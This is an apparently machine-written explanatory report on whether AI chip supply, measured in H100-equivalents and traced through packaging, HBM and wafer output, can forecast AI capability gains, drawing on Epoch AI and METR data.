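# Compute supply as a forecasting signal for AI capabilities across countries

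## What is compute supply, and why might it predict what AI can do?

Compute supply is the amount of computing capacity available for building and running artificial intelligence (AI) systems. Nearly all of it comes from specialised processors called AI chips, the best known of which are Nvidia's GPUs, Google's TPUs and Huawei's Ascend series. An AI model, the kind of system behind a chatbot or a coding assistant, is built by performing an enormous number of simple calculations on text and other data. Developers have generally got better models by using more of these calculations. Researchers can use chipmakers' accounts, analysts' figures and press reports to estimate how many AI chips companies have bought. If more chips lead to better models, these estimates can help forecast what models that nobody has trained yet will be able to do.

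### What an AI chip consists of

The word "chip" can mean either a single piece of silicon, which engineers call a die, or the finished device, which holds several dies in one package. Epoch AI, a research organisation that collects data on AI development, describes the parts of the finished device in a study of Huawei's production. The logic die does the arithmetic. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) sits beside it, storing data and moving it in and out of the logic die. Manufacturers make HBM by stacking memory dies, which fits far more memory into the same area. The logic die and HBM both rest on an interposer, usually a slab of silicon with dense copper wiring, which links them through thousands of short connections.

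A logic die cannot grow much beyond 850 square millimetres, so designers who want more computing power in one chip place several dies side by side. Nvidia's Blackwell chip joins two large logic dies with eight stacks of HBM. This joining step is called advanced packaging, and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC's version is called CoWoS. A shortage of logic dies, HBM or packaging capacity can stall chip production, even when the other two are plentiful. Epoch AI judges that HBM supply limits Huawei's output in 2026.

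### Rates, totals and H100-equivalents

The basic unit of computing work is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. The total work in a job such as training a model is measured in FLOP, while a chip's speed is measured in FLOP per second, which chipmakers confusingly write as FLOPS. One PFLOPS is a thousand trillion (10^15) operations per second.

The total for a training run follows from four numbers:

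total FLOP = number of chips × peak rate of each × share of the peak actually used × seconds

Nvidia's H100, a chip that began shipping in 2022, performs about 2 PFLOPS when it works with 8-bit numbers. If a developer ran 10,000 of them for 100 days at 40% of their peak rate, the run would total about 7 × 10^25 FLOP. Twice as many chips would reach the same total in 50 days if they still ran at 40% of peak. That percentage may fall, because communication among chips grows with their number, and arithmetic units sit idle while they wait for data. A count of chips therefore gives only the maximum rate of computation. The size of a training run also depends on how many chips a developer sets aside for it, for how long, and how well its engineers keep them busy.

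Since chips differ so much in speed, adding up units gives a poor measure of capacity. Epoch AI converts every chip into H100-equivalents (H100e):

capacity in H100e = number of chips × (peak 8-bit rate of the chip ÷ peak 8-bit rate of the H100)

Google's TPUv7 performs about 2.3 times as many 8-bit operations per second as an H100, so one million TPUv7s amount to about 2.3 million H100e. The definition has to specify a precision because most chips run faster at lower precision. Huawei's Ascend 950, for example, reaches 2 PFLOPS on 4-bit numbers and 1 PFLOPS on 8-bit numbers. For chips that don't support 8-bit operations, the definition uses the 16-bit rate.

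Converting chip counts to H100 equivalents (H100e) can greatly change a comparison. Epoch AI expects Huawei to make 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026 and Nvidia to make 5.9 million chips, about four times as many. In H100e, the forecasts are 880,000 for Huawei and 23 million for Nvidia, roughly 25 times as much.

However, H100e counts only arithmetic, and it uses a chip's theoretical peak rate. When a model answers a question, processing the question takes mostly arithmetic, but writing the answer piece by piece takes constant reading from memory. Epoch AI compares Nvidia's B300 with Huawei's Ascend 950DT, assuming they cost $40,000 and $20,000 respectively. The Nvidia chip performs about 3.4 times as much 4-bit arithmetic per dollar, but the two offer the same memory bandwidth per dollar. Nvidia's more mature software adds to its advantage, because it lets users get closer to the peak rate.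 An H100e total can therefore overstate or understate the real gap between two chips, depending on the work they do.

### From the factory to a released model

Developers use compute in three ways. Training compute goes into the final training of a model. Experimental compute goes into research runs that test methods, most of which never reach a product. Inference compute goes into running finished models for users. The same chips can often do all three, so a developer can double its chips without making its next training run any larger.

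A forecast based on chip supply relies on a chain of stages: factory output, chips sold, chips installed, compute reaching a developer, a training run, and finally a released model. Compute can be delayed or diverted between any two of them. Chipmakers may hold finished chips in inventory, which Epoch AI's ownership estimates exclude. They also record a sale when they deliver to their immediate customer, which may be a server assembler, and the chips start running weeks or months later. Once installed, chips are often used by someone other than their owner. OpenAI and Anthropic rent the great majority of their compute from cloud companies such as Microsoft, Amazon and Google, while Google divides its own chips among its AI laboratory Google DeepMind, its other products and outside customers. A developer must then divide its compute among training, experiments and inference, and it may not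 release a model it trains.

A useful forecasting indicator comes early, is measurable, and has a stable relation to the outcome. Economists watch building permits because builders obtain them months before a house stands, officials count them, and builders finish most of the houses. Chip supply comes early, because nobody can train a model on a chip that has not been made. It is only moderately easy to measure, because Nvidia publishes its revenue but each buyer's share of the chips has to be estimated, so Epoch AI gives ranges for its main figures.

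The weak point of compute as a predictor is that its relationship to capability can change. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, recently spent eleven weeks studying how Anthropic uses AI in its own research. According to *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* in The Indian Express, METR found that since October 2025 the scores of Anthropic's models on the company's own capability index had grown about 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, and attributed most of the acceleration to AI assistance in research. Some of the models behind the finding had finished training between July and October 2026 and remained unreleased. A forecaster who projected Anthropic's progress from its training compute, assuming the earlier relationship still held, would have expected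 only about half the gain, and one who looked only at released models would have missed part of it.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot fully check this finding. It is still a concrete example of capability speeding up without a matching change in training compute.

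### Measuring what models can do

A forecast also needs a definite outcome to predict, and "better AI" is too vague to serve. Two measures have become standard.

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines an AI model's results on many benchmarks, which are standard tests with fixed scoring, into one number. A statistical model estimates each AI model's capability and each benchmark's difficulty together from all the recorded scores, so good results on hard benchmarks count for more. Epoch AI requires at least four benchmark results before it gives a model a score.

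The scale is arbitrary, like a temperature scale, so only differences between scores are meaningful. Epoch AI set Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in June 2024, at 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5, from August 2025, at 150. In principle, a rise from 140 to 150 is as large an advance as one from 100 to 110. According to Epoch AI, the best score at any date (the frontier) has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. At that pace, one point equals about 26 days of progress.

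Small gaps between ECI scores mean little. In the data of 1 September 2026, the highest score was 162.5, for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, with a 90% interval from 159.3 to 165.8. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro scored 161.7, well inside that range. The two models that anchor the scale have no interval because, as Epoch AI explains, every other model's uncertainty is relative to them. Scores also shift a little when new results are added, so a forecast in ECI points has to name the edition of the data it refers to. The index is built from benchmarks, and developers can tune a model to do well on well-known ones, in which case its score overstates what it can do elsewhere.

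The other measure, the time horizon, has a more tangible unit. It comes from METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). The evaluators time skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, then have an AI agent (a model with tools that let it act on a computer) attempt the same tasks. They fit a curve to the results:

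probability of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

Here t is the time a person needs for the task, b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the 50% time horizon, the value of t at which the formula gives one half.

Hours on this scale measure a task's difficulty, not how long the model runs. Agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. A model's chance of success also varies among tasks of similar length, so a two-hour horizon does not mean a 50% chance on every two-hour task. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, whose horizon was about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The human times are for a capable newcomer, such as a freelancer, who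 lacks the background knowledge of someone long on the job.

Time horizons depend heavily on the kind of task. In a note on the measure's limits, METR (2026) reports horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for work that requires looking at a screen and operating it. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* reports that agents' estimated success rate on the company's own research tasks of two to four hours rose from 23% in March 2026 to 46% in October. That would put the 50% horizon on such tasks at no more than a few hours. Yet by May, METR had tested models so strong that it considered any measurement above 16 hours unreliable with the tasks it then had. The two measurements cover different models and tasks, so they do not contradict each other, but a horizon measured on tidy test problems cannot be applied to research work.

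METR has since added harder tasks, in a November 2026 update by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Some are far longer and some call for judgment, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). For one task, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff found none of the results useful.

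For forecasting, the growth rate of the horizon is more reliable than its level. METR estimates that a single horizon could be off by about a factor of two in either direction. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a pseudonymous reanalysis on the forum LessWrong, found that plausible errors in the human times could change horizons by a factor of 2.3 but changed the doubling time by less than 10%. Even so, equal numbers of doublings need not represent equal progress. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) re-estimated the horizons on 228 tasks and 26 models and found that difficulty for AI hardly rises between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains.

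The two measures give similar rates of progress. When the ECI began, Epoch AI noted that five points corresponded roughly to one doubling of the time horizon. Fourteen points a year would then mean a doubling about every 4.3 months, close to the four months that Newsroom America gives for METR's plot. This is some evidence that both measures track the same underlying progress, though both also favour tasks that a computer can grade.

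### What a forecast from compute has to answer

These units make it possible to ask three specific questions about whether chips predict AI progress. First, how many months after chip supply speeds up or slows down does the progress of the best models change? Second, if compute grows by a given factor, how many ECI points or doublings of the time horizon follow? Third, if one country has several times the compute of another, how far ahead are its models, in points or in months? The main comparison is between the United States and China, since nearly all frontier models come from one or the other.

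Some forecasts need a more accurate chip count than others. A forecaster can get the timing of a slowdown right even if the count is consistently 30% too high, because the timing depends only on how the count changes. The same error largely cancels out when comparing two countries if it affects both alike, but not if one country's chips appear in company accounts while the other's are smuggled in or sit in a rented data centre abroad.

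## How do researchers count the AI chips being made and sold?

Nobody publishes a full count of the world's AI chips. Chipmakers report revenue every quarter but rarely disclose how many chips they sold. The most complete public estimate is Epoch AI's AI Chip Sales dataset, which uses financial figures to estimate the number of chips where a company's accounts allow it. Epoch AI aims to count all delivered chips, including those not yet installed in a data centre.

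### From Nvidia's revenue to H100-equivalents

Nvidia is the easiest case. It supplies over 60% of the compute in the dataset, and it reports revenue from AI chips and servers ("compute" revenue) separately from networking equipment. The calculation in Epoch AI's *Methodology* first gives the number of chips, which Epoch AI then converts into H100e:

units of a chip = compute revenue × that chip's share ÷ its average price

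In the quarter that ended on 26 January 2025, for example, Nvidia was starting to sell its Blackwell generation, which brought in $11 billion, about a third of data-centre revenue. The price per chip is less certain. Analysts' figures for a rack of 72 Blackwell chips ranged from $2.6 million to $3.5 million, or $36,000 to $49,000 per chip, but part of that pays for networking and for components that other companies supply. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had mentioned $30,000 to $40,000 for a single chip. Epoch AI estimated $35,000 to $40,000, then widened the range to $33,000–42,000, an adjustment it calls "somewhat unprincipled".

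Dividing $11 billion by those two prices gives between 262,000 and 333,000 chips, or about 295,000 at the middle price of $37,200. Each chip performs 2.53 times as many 8-bit operations per second as an H100, so the quarter's Blackwell sales equal roughly 750,000 H100e. Counting only the uncertainty in price, the range is 660,000 to 840,000.

Nvidia's quarters don't match the calendar, so Epoch AI assumes a steady rate of sales within each one. About 65 of this quarter's 91 days fell in 2024, which puts some 210,000 of the chips in the last calendar quarter of that year. The dataset has 201,000. Part of the difference comes from software and cloud services, which Epoch AI puts at 1 to 5% of compute revenue and removes before it divides. For the same calendar quarter, Epoch AI gives these figures for Nvidia:

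| Chip | Units | 90% interval | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 and H200 | 681,000 | 580,000–797,000 | 681,000 |
| H20 (made for China) | 325,000 | 251,000–424,000 | 49,000 |
| B200 (Blackwell) | 201,000 | 172,000–235,000 | 508,000 |

The intervals reflect uncertainty about inputs such as prices. For some makers, Epoch AI runs a simulation that repeatedly draws each uncertain input at random from its range, then uses the middle 90% of the results as the interval. In most rows of the dataset, the top of the interval is about twice the bottom. Nvidia's intervals are narrower because its financial accounts leave less to estimate.

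B200s made up a sixth of the units in that quarter and two-fifths of the compute, so the split of revenue between generations affects the compute total a good deal. A dollar spent on B200s bought nearly twice as much compute as a dollar spent on H100s, so moving $1 billion of revenue from H100s to B200s would add about 32,000 H100e.

Outsiders rarely get to check these estimates, but in late 2025 Huang disclosed that Nvidia had shipped 4 million Hopper chips (H100s and H200s) and 3 million Blackwells through October, excluding China. (His slide showed 6 million Blackwells because he counted the two dies in each chip separately.) Epoch AI's model estimates 4.3 million Hoppers and 2.54 million Blackwells. The Blackwell estimate is 15% too low, and even if sales had reached the top of the model's 90% interval in every quarter, they would total only 2.97 million. Epoch AI may have assumed prices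 that were too high, or cheaper versions of the chip may have sold better than it expected.

The close match on Hoppers is weaker evidence than it looks, because You, Somala and Edelman (2025) adjusted their model to fit the Nvidia figure that was supposed to test it. In *AI Chip Sales Documentation*, they report finding a bug that made their code use higher prices than they intended. After they fixed it, the model's estimate exceeded the number of Hoppers Nvidia had disclosed, so they raised their price assumptions, which left the total close to what it was before the fix.

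### Chips that never reach the open market

Other makers reveal less. AMD reports data-centre revenue that mixes AI chips with ordinary processors, so Epoch AI estimates the AI part from occasional remarks, such as AMD's statement that its AI chip revenue exceeded $5 billion in 2024.

Google kept its TPUs for itself and its cloud customers until 2026, so there was no selling price to look up. Researchers can instead use the revenue reported by Broadcom, the chip designer that Google buys TPUs from rather than dealing directly with the factory. Broadcom took in $12.2 billion from AI semiconductors in its 2024 financial year and says 65–70% of such revenue comes from custom AI chips, which is about $8–8.5 billion. Subtracting the roughly $1 billion that Meta reported spending with Broadcom leaves $7–7.5 billion for Google.

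To turn this into chips, Epoch AI builds up a price from the cost of the logic die, memory, packaging and assembly, and then adds Broadcom's profit margin:

price = production cost ÷ (1 − margin)

A TPUv7 costs roughly $5,000 to make. With a margin of around 60%, Google pays about $12,000. One semiconductor research firm put the price at $8,000. At that price, the same spending would have bought 50% more TPUv7s.

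The assumed mix of chip generations can matter even more. In January 2026, You and colleagues revised the TPU model after experts told them that Google's production switches quickly from one generation to the next. The estimated number of TPUs rose by 5%, but their estimated total compute rose by 36% because the revised model counted more of them as newer, faster chips.

Amazon designs its Trainium chips in-house and rents them out, so researchers have no sales to trace. The first estimate, by You and colleagues, started from two data-centre campuses that Amazon built for Anthropic in Indiana and Mississippi. Satellite images and company statements suggested that these held 1.3 million Trainium2 chips. The researchers guessed that this was about half of all Trainium2s and estimated a total of 2.5 million, with a plausible range of 2 to 3 million. In February 2026 Amazon announced that 1.4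 million had "landed". The estimate was too high by a factor of 1.8, and Amazon's figure was well below the range.

Morgan Stanley analysts had used TSMC's packaging allocations to make a better forecast of 1.1 million Trainium2s for 2025, which fits Amazon's disclosure well. You et al. had written that this forecast now looked like an underestimate. The overcount of 1.1 million chips had little effect on the world total, since it amounts to about 740,000 H100e, or 5% of the total at the time.

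For Huawei, Epoch AI chooses among analysts' estimates. For 2025, these ranged from 200,000 Ascend chips, according to the US Commerce Department, to 805,000, according to the research firm SemiAnalysis. Epoch AI settled on about 800,000, largely because SemiAnalysis gave the most detail. It also attaches 90% intervals to its Huawei figures, but warns readers not to take them too literally.

### The world total and its growth

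The total was more than 15 million H100e when The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* reported the dataset's release on 8 January 2026. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*, the chips alone would draw over 10 gigawatts at full load, roughly twice New York City's average consumption. Servers and buildings would need extra power.

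A later edition of the documentation gives about 20 million H100e, over 10 million of them sold in 2025. The January figures included Nvidia's sales only up to 26 October 2025. Most of the 5 million increase comes from adding its sales for the rest of that year and from the higher TPU estimates, not from deliveries in early 2026. *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* also uses 20 million as the total sold by the end of 2025, and estimates that about 16 million of these were running, assuming that a chip takes one quarter to get from sale to operation.

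The published total is well out of date by late 2026. Voronoi's *The Companies That Sell the Most AI Chips* reports that makers shipped about 4.5 million H100e in the last quarter of 2025 alone. An extrapolation that assumes quarterly sales kept growing 2.5 times a year puts the total above 40 million by the end of September 2026.

Estimates of the growth rate have changed as well. In January 2026, Epoch AI fitted an exponential trend to quarterly sales since 2022, measured in H100e, and found that they had grown by a factor of 3.3 a year (90% interval 2.7 to 4.1), doubling about every seven months. In October, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported slower growth since 2024, by a factor of about 2.5 a year, or a doubling every nine months. The January estimate was higher because it included 2023, when Epoch AI estimates that sales grew roughly sixfold as Nvidia's H100 met the demand that followed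 ChatGPT.

Over two years, growth of 3.3 times a year multiplies quarterly sales by 11, while growth of 2.5 times a year multiplies them by 6. The newer rate is the better starting point for a forecast. There are signs of a further slowdown, but they are not statistically significant and may reflect a lull between chip generations, since Nvidia had not yet recorded revenue from its next chip, Rubin, in the quarter that ended in July 2026.

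Another reason to prefer the later trend is that the early data are incomplete. Nvidia's figures begin in 2022, Google's at the end of that year, and all other makers' in 2024. Epoch AI considers the effect on the growth rate minimal, but in its January table, AMD, Amazon and Huawei account for about 25% of the compute sold in the first quarter of 2024. Including them only from that point makes growth since 2022 look somewhat faster than it was. A trend that starts in 2024 avoids this problem.

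The count leaves out some makers, including Intel, start-ups such as Cerebras and Groq, and Meta and Microsoft, which design chips for their own use. Epoch AI believes these companies' chips together provide less than 10% of the world's AI compute. It acknowledges that this estimate rests partly on tacit knowledge, since people in the field would be hearing more about any of these makers that had reached AMD's scale.

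Epoch AI also doesn't subtract failed or retired chips. So far this makes little difference, because the chips it records from before 2024 total only about 1.6 million H100e. If owners had scrapped all of them, the 20 million would fall by 8%. The omission will matter more when growth slows and the much larger batches from 2024 and 2025 wear out.

### What H100e hides

Nvidia's H20 shows the main defect of the H100e unit. Nvidia cut down its H100 design so that it could sell the chip in China under American export rules, and sold about 1.5 million H20s before and shortly after the US government blocked exports in April 2025. The dataset counts these as only 224,000 H100e, because each performs 15% as many 8-bit operations per second as an H100.

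The cuts did not affect the H20's memory. According to Nvidia's specifications, the H20 moves 4 terabytes (TB) of data per second, compared with 3.35 TB for the H100. Memory speed matters most while a model is writing its answer, so the H20 is a strong chip for inference. If memory speed were the only limit, 1.5 million H20s could do the work of 1.8 million H100s, eight times what the H100e figure suggests. Comparing China with the United States in H100e therefore understates how well H20s can serve users.

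Epoch AI has also measured supply in memory bandwidth, by multiplying the number of chips of each type by the speed of their memory. The total is 68–75 million TB per second. H20s provide about 8% of that bandwidth, but little more than 1% of the world's H100e.

A dataset measured in H100 equivalents (H100e) can combine the H100 and H200 because they do arithmetic equally fast, but counting memory requires separating them, since the H200 has 76% more memory, and its memory is faster. Nvidia doesn't report the two separately, so Epoch AI estimated the split by fitting an S-shaped curve to six pieces of evidence. These included trade-press reports that imply H200s were about 5% of Hopper shipments in the second quarter of 2024 and a majority by the fourth. Epoch AI also used a US rule that caps H200 exports to China at half of American sales. Since press reports put the Chinese allowance at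 up to 1 million, it inferred that Nvidia had made about 2 million.

Memory bandwidth grew by a factor of 4.0 to 4.5 a year, compared with 3.3 for arithmetic in the January trend. Bandwidth may have grown faster, but the evidence is thin. The bandwidth range covers only uncertainty about which variants of each chip the manufacturers shipped, and it already overlaps with the interval for arithmetic.

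A November 2026 analysis by Epoch AI gives stronger evidence that H100e understates growth in inference. It combined Epoch's sales figures with an index of how well chips perform when they run models. Capacity for agentic inference, in which a model works through a task over many steps, had grown 4.6 times in a year, while 8-bit compute had grown 2.6 times. A forecast based on H100e would have put the increase in how much work AI agents could do at little more than half its actual size.

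H100e is a better guide to training, where a chip processes large batches of text at once and arithmetic speed is more often the limit. But the chip specifications used to calculate it can be incomplete. For example, Huawei has not published an 8-bit speed for its Ascend 910C, so Epoch AI assumes the chip is twice as fast at 8-bit as at 16-bit.

### Quicker but cruder measures

A forecaster who doesn't want to estimate prices and chip types can fall back on simpler figures:

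| Measure | What it captures | How soon it appears | Main distortion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia's compute revenue | Money from AI chips, some servers and a little software | About a month after each quarter | Leaves out Google's and Amazon's chips; each generation gives more compute per dollar |
| Cloud companies' capital spending | Buildings, power equipment, networking and chips | About a month after each quarter, with plans for the year announced ahead | Chips are only a part, and the part can change |
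| Chips named in research papers | Which hardware researchers say they used | Months or years after the chips ship | Leading developers publish little |

Nvidia's revenue is the best of the three measures because it comes from audited accounts and can be used without guessing prices. But it understates growth in compute when a new generation of chips arrives. Nvidia's compute revenue grew by a factor of 2.6 between the financial years ending in January 2024 and January 2025, while the computing power it sold, measured in H100 equivalents, rose about threefold between 2023 and 2024 in Epoch AI's table.

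Capital spending is a less direct measure of chip purchases. Google's rose from $52 billion in 2024 to between $91 billion and $93 billion in 2025. Epoch AI estimates that Google spent $12–13 billion on TPUs in 2025, about 14% of that year's total. Google also buys Nvidia chips, but much of the money goes into land, buildings and other equipment. But companies announce their capital spending plans in advance, which gives some idea of demand for chips not yet made.

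Research papers are the weakest guide to chip supply. Air Street Press' *State of AI Report Compute Index 2026* (2026) counts how often papers name each chip and projects 49,339 mentions for 2026, 91% of them for Nvidia. TPU mentions were down 7%, although TPU shipments, measured in H100 equivalents, doubled in a single quarter of 2026. Papers lag badly behind chip supply, though Air Street Press regards those by early adopters as a leading indicator of what industry will use. Hopper sales peaked in the third quarter of 2024, but mentions of Hopper's H100 and H200 more than doubled only in 2026. Blackwell made up over three-quarters of the compute Nvidia sold in early 2025 but accounts for 902 of the projected mentions.

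The same index lists known computing clusters, but such lists miss most chips too. It includes about 461,000 Hopper chips in operation, roughly one in nine of the 4 million that Huang said Nvidia had sold. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* covers much more, an estimated 44% of global AI compute across 86 sites. Lists of sites also record where the chips are, which cannot be worked out from a maker's revenue.

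## Do packaging and memory output show in advance how many chips will come?

An estimate built on chipmakers' revenue counts chips that customers already have. Factories make the parts of those chips weeks or months earlier, so the output of parts could show how many chips are on the way. Since a shortage of logic dies, HBM or packaging can each hold up production, the scarcest of the three sets the number of finished chips:

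chips = the smallest of (logic dies ÷ dies per chip), (HBM stacks ÷ stacks per chip) and (chips the packaging lines can handle)

Suppose Nvidia has 2 million good dies, 6 million memory stacks and packaging capacity for 900,000 chips. Each Blackwell chip needs two dies and eight stacks, so there are enough dies for 1 million chips but only enough memory for 750,000, and Nvidia can finish 750,000. Doubling the packaging capacity would add no chips, while 10% more memory would add 75,000. A forecaster therefore needs to know which input limits production and how much of it factories produce.

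### Epoch AI's component model

Epoch AI's *AI chip components documentation* describes a model of how much HBM, CoWoS packaging and advanced logic went into the chips of Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon in each quarter of 2024 and 2025. Manufacturers make logic dies on wafers, which are silicon discs 300 mm across, and then cut the dies apart. "Advanced" here means TSMC's 5-nanometre (5 nm) and newer 3 nm manufacturing generations, or nodes.

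The model estimates when packaging and memory were used by counting back from the quarterly chip sales described in the previous section. Epoch AI assumes that a chip enters packaging and uses its HBM about eight weeks before its sale. For chips sold in the second quarter, it therefore assigns two-thirds of the packaging and memory to the first quarter and one-third to the second. It assumes factories finish the logic wafers ten weeks before the sale, which puts about 77% of them in the first quarter.

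The next step adds chips that had been made but not sold. Nvidia's accounts for January 2026 list $21.4 billion of inventory, and Epoch AI attributes 70–80% of it to AI chips. Companies record inventory at production cost, so dividing its value by the cost of one chip estimates the number of chips. Nvidia also wrote off $1.9 billion of H20s after the US restricted their export in April 2025. The model converts that into 600,000 to 700,000 chips, which matches independent reports. This comparison is one of the few direct tests of the model's cost figures. Other parts of the correction are closer to guesses. For example, Epoch AI assumes that 70% of Nvidia's half-finished chips had already reached packaging, but Nvidia's accounts don't show this.

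The model then converts chips into materials:

CoWoS wafers = chips ÷ (chips per CoWoS wafer × packaging yield)

logic wafers = chips ÷ (chips per logic wafer × die yield × packaging yield)

HBM spending = chips × gigabytes per chip × price per gigabyte ÷ packaging yield

Yield is the share of output that works. Packaging yield appears in all three formulas because a failed package ruins the dies and memory already attached to it. At advanced nodes, die yields are typically 50–85%. Packaging yields are 95–99% for CoWoS-S, the simpler version of TSMC's process, and lower for CoWoS-L, the version Blackwell needs.

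Finally, Epoch AI divides each designer's consumption by world supply, which it estimates differently for each component. For logic, it divides TSMC's revenue from each node by a wafer price and scales the result up slightly to account for other manufacturers. For HBM, it uses suppliers' revenue and market shares, checked against a world market of $18 billion in 2024 and $35 billion in 2025. TSMC doesn't publish its packaging capacity, so Epoch AI takes analysts' figures for the end of each year and draws a straight line between them.

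Epoch AI found that in 2025 the four designers used over 90% of CoWoS capacity and of HBM by value, but only about 12% of advanced logic dies. It concluded that packaging and memory were the main limits on AI chip production. The model's full methodology uses different assumptions about delays and half-finished chips. Its estimates of 87% for CoWoS, 90% for HBM and 10% for logic support the same conclusion.

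AI chip designers' high share of HBM and CoWoS packaging does not prove a shortage, though. Manufacturers make both almost exclusively for AI, so these designers would take most of the supply even during a glut. Their low share of logic wafers doesn't prove that logic was plentiful either, since phone and PC makers kept the same factories busy. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) argues more convincingly that AI companies could get more logic wafers by outbidding other customers, but had to wait for new capacity to get more packaging or memory.

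### How the bottleneck moved

Changes in these shares over time are more informative. In the last quarter of 2024 and the first quarter of 2025, the four designers used 98% and 99% of CoWoS capacity. TSMC then raised capacity from about 39,000 wafers a month to 66,000 by the end of 2025, and the share they used fell to between 83% and 86%.

The four designers' share of HBM use, by contrast, rose from 64–68% during 2024 to 92% in the third quarter of 2025 and 97% in the fourth. Each chip took far more HBM than before (288 gigabytes on Nvidia's B300, compared with 80 on the H100), and new US export rules shut most Chinese buyers out of the market from December 2024. Nvidia's HBM consumption nearly tripled in value, from $8.4 billion to $24.3 billion, while the whole market doubled.

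Epoch AI warns that these quarterly figures are less reliable than the annual ones because they depend on exactly when each chip used its materials. The packaging estimate for early 2025 is especially unreliable. In many of the model's simulation runs for that quarter, the four designers used more packaging than existed.

The market research firm TrendForce disagrees that packaging became easier to get, and its *AI Competition Turns into a Supply Chain Arms Race* (2026) describes CoWoS as continuously short since 2023. The two accounts can be partly reconciled, because industry reports in mid-2025 described growing stocks of CoWoS-S while CoWoS-L remained tight. A combined total would show spare capacity that could not be used to make Blackwell chips.

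Packaging was tight again in 2026. In June, TrendForce (2026) relayed a Taiwanese newspaper's report that supply was about 20% short of demand and that the gap would narrow to 10% by the end of the year. A month later, TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, called capacity "extremely tight" (Wang, 2026, *TSMC's CoWoS capacity remains 'extremely tight' as OSAT partners ramp expansion*). In September, Chen (2026, *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight*) reported that customers still could not get enough CoWoS, 3 nm or 2 nm capacity.

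The memory shortage looks worse. SK hynix, one of three large HBM makers, announced in October that its memory was "effectively sold out" through 2029, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *SK hynix says DRAM, HBM booked through 2029* (2026). That claim includes orders still under negotiation, and SK hynix benefits when customers expect a shortage. Its signed long-term contracts, which cover more than half of its capacity for 2027 and 2028, are firmer evidence. SK hynix (2026) expects demand to exceed supply through 2030, partly because new plants take a long time to build.

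Wafers at 3 nm have become the third constraint. TrendForce reports that AI chips are moving from 4 nm to 3 nm before most high-end phone and PC processors have moved from 3 nm to 2 nm. TSMC's investment suggests that it expects the demand to last. The *Q1 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026) explains that the company has historically stopped adding capacity to a node once the node reached its target capacity, but is now building new 3 nm factories.

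Chip output can grow quickly during a shortage, so forecasters can't assume that tight supply means flat output. TSMC's revenue was $46.7 billion in the third quarter of 2026, and 3 nm accounted for 33% of its wafer revenue, according to Toyo Keizai's *半導体TSMCの売上高が予想上限を超え､10～12月期も2桁増収へ* (2026). In late 2025, wafers made up about 85% of TSMC's total revenue. If that share has held, Epoch AI's usual price of $20,000 per wafer implies about 650,000 3 nm wafers in the quarter, up from 400,000 in the last quarter of 2025. Even at $22,000 per wafer, the top of Epoch AI's price range, output would have grown by almost half in nine months.

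### How much warning each indicator gives

Plans for new factories are the earliest sign of future chip supply. According to Focus Taiwan, Wei estimates that a factory takes two to three years to build and another one to two to reach mass production, or three to five years in all. A new node takes five to seven years, including technology development, according to TSMC's *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026).

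These schedules show roughly when new 3 nm capacity will arrive. In April, TSMC expected a new factory in Tainan to start volume production in the first half of 2027, one in Arizona in the second half, and one in Japan in 2028. UDN's *整理包／「掌握每一個機會」產業景氣風向球 台積電法說會八大重點一次看* (2026) reports two changes from October: TSMC now expects Arizona to start in the third quarter of 2027, and plans another Tainan factory for the first half of 2028. A 3 nm factory TSMC has not yet announced is therefore unlikely to affect chip supply before about 2029.

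However, TSMC can increase output without waiting for new buildings, and is doing so by converting 5 nm equipment to 3 nm and raising the productivity of existing lines. Packaging capacity also takes less time to add. In October 2024, TrendForce (2024) relayed a report that TSMC had already ordered its packaging equipment for 2026, which gave anyone following those orders more than a year's notice.

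The delays between components and finished chips are much shorter:

| Indicator | Time to shipment | Time to a running chip | Time to the end of a training run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finished logic wafers | 8–16 weeks | 5–7 months | 8–10 months |
| HBM purchases | 8–16 weeks | 5–7 months | 8–10 months |
| Start of packaging | 6–10 weeks | 4–5 months | 8–9 months |
| Shipment of the chip | none | 3 months | 6 months |

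The times to shipment come from Epoch AI. Its methodology gives 8–14 weeks for logic, and its separate analysis of 2025 uses 16, so the table includes both. The delays overlap because the wafers and memory meet at the packaging stage. Adding the first three rows would therefore count the same weeks more than once. The times exclude the weeks a wafer spends in the factory before it is finished, and Epoch AI's model has no separate figure for those weeks.

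The other two columns rest on weaker evidence. They use Epoch AI's assumption that a chip takes one quarter to go from sale to operation, then add a training run of 100 days, the length used in this report's first example. Both are round numbers without a measured range, because developers rarely publish when a training run began or how long the chips had been ready. Delays in getting electricity can make installation take much longer. Release adds a further wait that is even harder to predict, as with the unreleased Anthropic models in METR's study.

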